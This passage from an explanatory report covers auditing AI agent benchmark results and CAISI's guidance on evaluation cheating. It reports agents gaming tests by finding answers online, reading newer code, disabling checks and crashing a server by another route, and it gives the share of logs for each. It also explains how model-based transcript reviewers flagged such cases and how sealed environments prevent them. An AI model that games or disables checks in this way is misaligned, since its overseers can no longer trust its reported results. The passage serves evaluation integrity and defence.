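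A second reader can check the first reader's grades. In *Gaming Without an Attacker* (2026), a study of language models that repeatedly rewrite programs, a second model regraded all 21 audited cases without seeing the first grades. Every grade followed a fixed list of rules and had to cite concrete evidence, such as a line of code. The second model attributed some small losses to noise. The researchers kept their original grade because the losses were all in the same direction, and readers who disagree can see the evidence and the reason.

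### How CAISI's advice compares

CAISI's advice is mainly about agents that cheat. Hamin and Edelman, in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, define this as exploiting a gap between what a task should measure and how somebody implemented it. Their definition does not depend on whether the agent meant to deceive anyone. In CAISI's own logs, they found at least the following shares of attempts that succeeded by cheating:

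| Benchmark | Method | Share of logs |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench | Finding answers online | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Reading newer code | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Disabling checks in the code | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench, CAISI's version | Crashing the server by another route | 4.8% |

CVE-Bench asks agents to exploit a particular software vulnerability. Even its rate is far too low to produce a 23-point gain. But these are minimum figures from 2025 models, and later studies found much higher rates in some agents.

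CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) describes how CAISI searched for these cases. Three language models reviewed each transcript, using a list of known types of cheating, the agent's score and the intended solution. Each model rated from 1 to 10 how confident it was that the agent had cheated. CAISI reported detections with an average rating of at least 5, after people had confirmed the successful cheating attempts. During development, CAISI started with reviewers that flagged too much, because people can dismiss a false alarm but may never see a missed case.

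CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* recommends removing answers from the environment, limiting internet access, and keeping scoring files where the agent can't change them. CAISI now runs its coding evaluations offline. In its cybersecurity evaluations, it allows access to software packages and approved websites because some legitimate work depends on them.

It also recommends stating exactly the rules that evaluators will enforce. CAISI's old CVE-Bench prompt prohibited looking up any further details of the vulnerability. The new one lets the agent download and inspect the target's source code but still forbids looking up analyses of the vulnerability or ready-made attacks. Such changes make later evaluations fairer, but an auditor who changes the instructions has to rerun both agents with the new ones. Otherwise, the comparison mixes the change in the agent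 with a change in the rules.

CAISI suggests finding and discarding the affected attempts when violations are rare, and automatically marking them as failures when violations are common. The choice can change the measured gain. In the invented case, counting the 22 and 8 passes with leaked answers as failures gives scores of 61.0% and 57.0%, a gain of 4.0 points. Discarding those attempts gives 63.3% and 57.8%, a gain of 5.6 points. The sealed rerun gave a gain of 4.3 points. Marking the attempts as failures assumes that the agent couldn't have solved any of those tasks honestly, while discarding them assumes that it would have done as well on them as on the rest. A sealed rerun requires neither assumption, but it costs more.

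CAISI's recommendations are closest to the transcript review and sealed rerun in the sequence above. They would not have found the largest fault in the invented case, because neither agent was exploiting anything when the parser rejected its correct answers. The International Network recommends general checks that are more likely to find that kind of fault, such as reading failed runs for formatting errors and testing automated graders against human judgement.

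### What an audit report should disclose

Readers need enough detail to tell whether a corrected score is better than the original. For an audited gain, that means:

- what prompted the audit, and whether the team had set that trigger in advance
- the original and corrected scores of both agents, with intervals and the number of runs
- the exact versions and settings of the models, scaffolds, parser and grader, including internet access and time limits
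- every check the team ran, including those that found nothing, and every check it skipped
- how many answers and transcripts people read, how they chose them, and how often readers disagreed
- what counted as a violation, and how the team scored it
- how many versions of the agent the team had scored on the held-out tasks
- who did the audit, and whether they had a stake in the result.

Ordinary evaluation reports often omit such details. *Evaluation Cards*, which proposes a format for presenting results, examined 101,843 results from 635 benchmarks and found systematic gaps in what developers report. CAISI reports in its guidance that it had been running SWE-bench Verified with internet access while other evaluators ran it without. It found no clear preferred setting in the benchmark's documentation, so it learned of the difference by reading the transcripts those evaluators had published.

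Publishing transcripts also lets others repeat the audit when somebody discovers a new fault, as happened with SWE-bench's public logs after the Git history leak. Companies may have good reasons to keep some logs private, such as protecting trade secrets and users' privacy or keeping answers out of training data. Kirgis and colleagues propose removing sensitive material and giving independent evaluators controlled access. CAISI suggests publishing transcripts for a representative subset of tasks, which leaves the rest of the test set private. For a disputed gain, that subset should include both agents' attempts at the same tasks.
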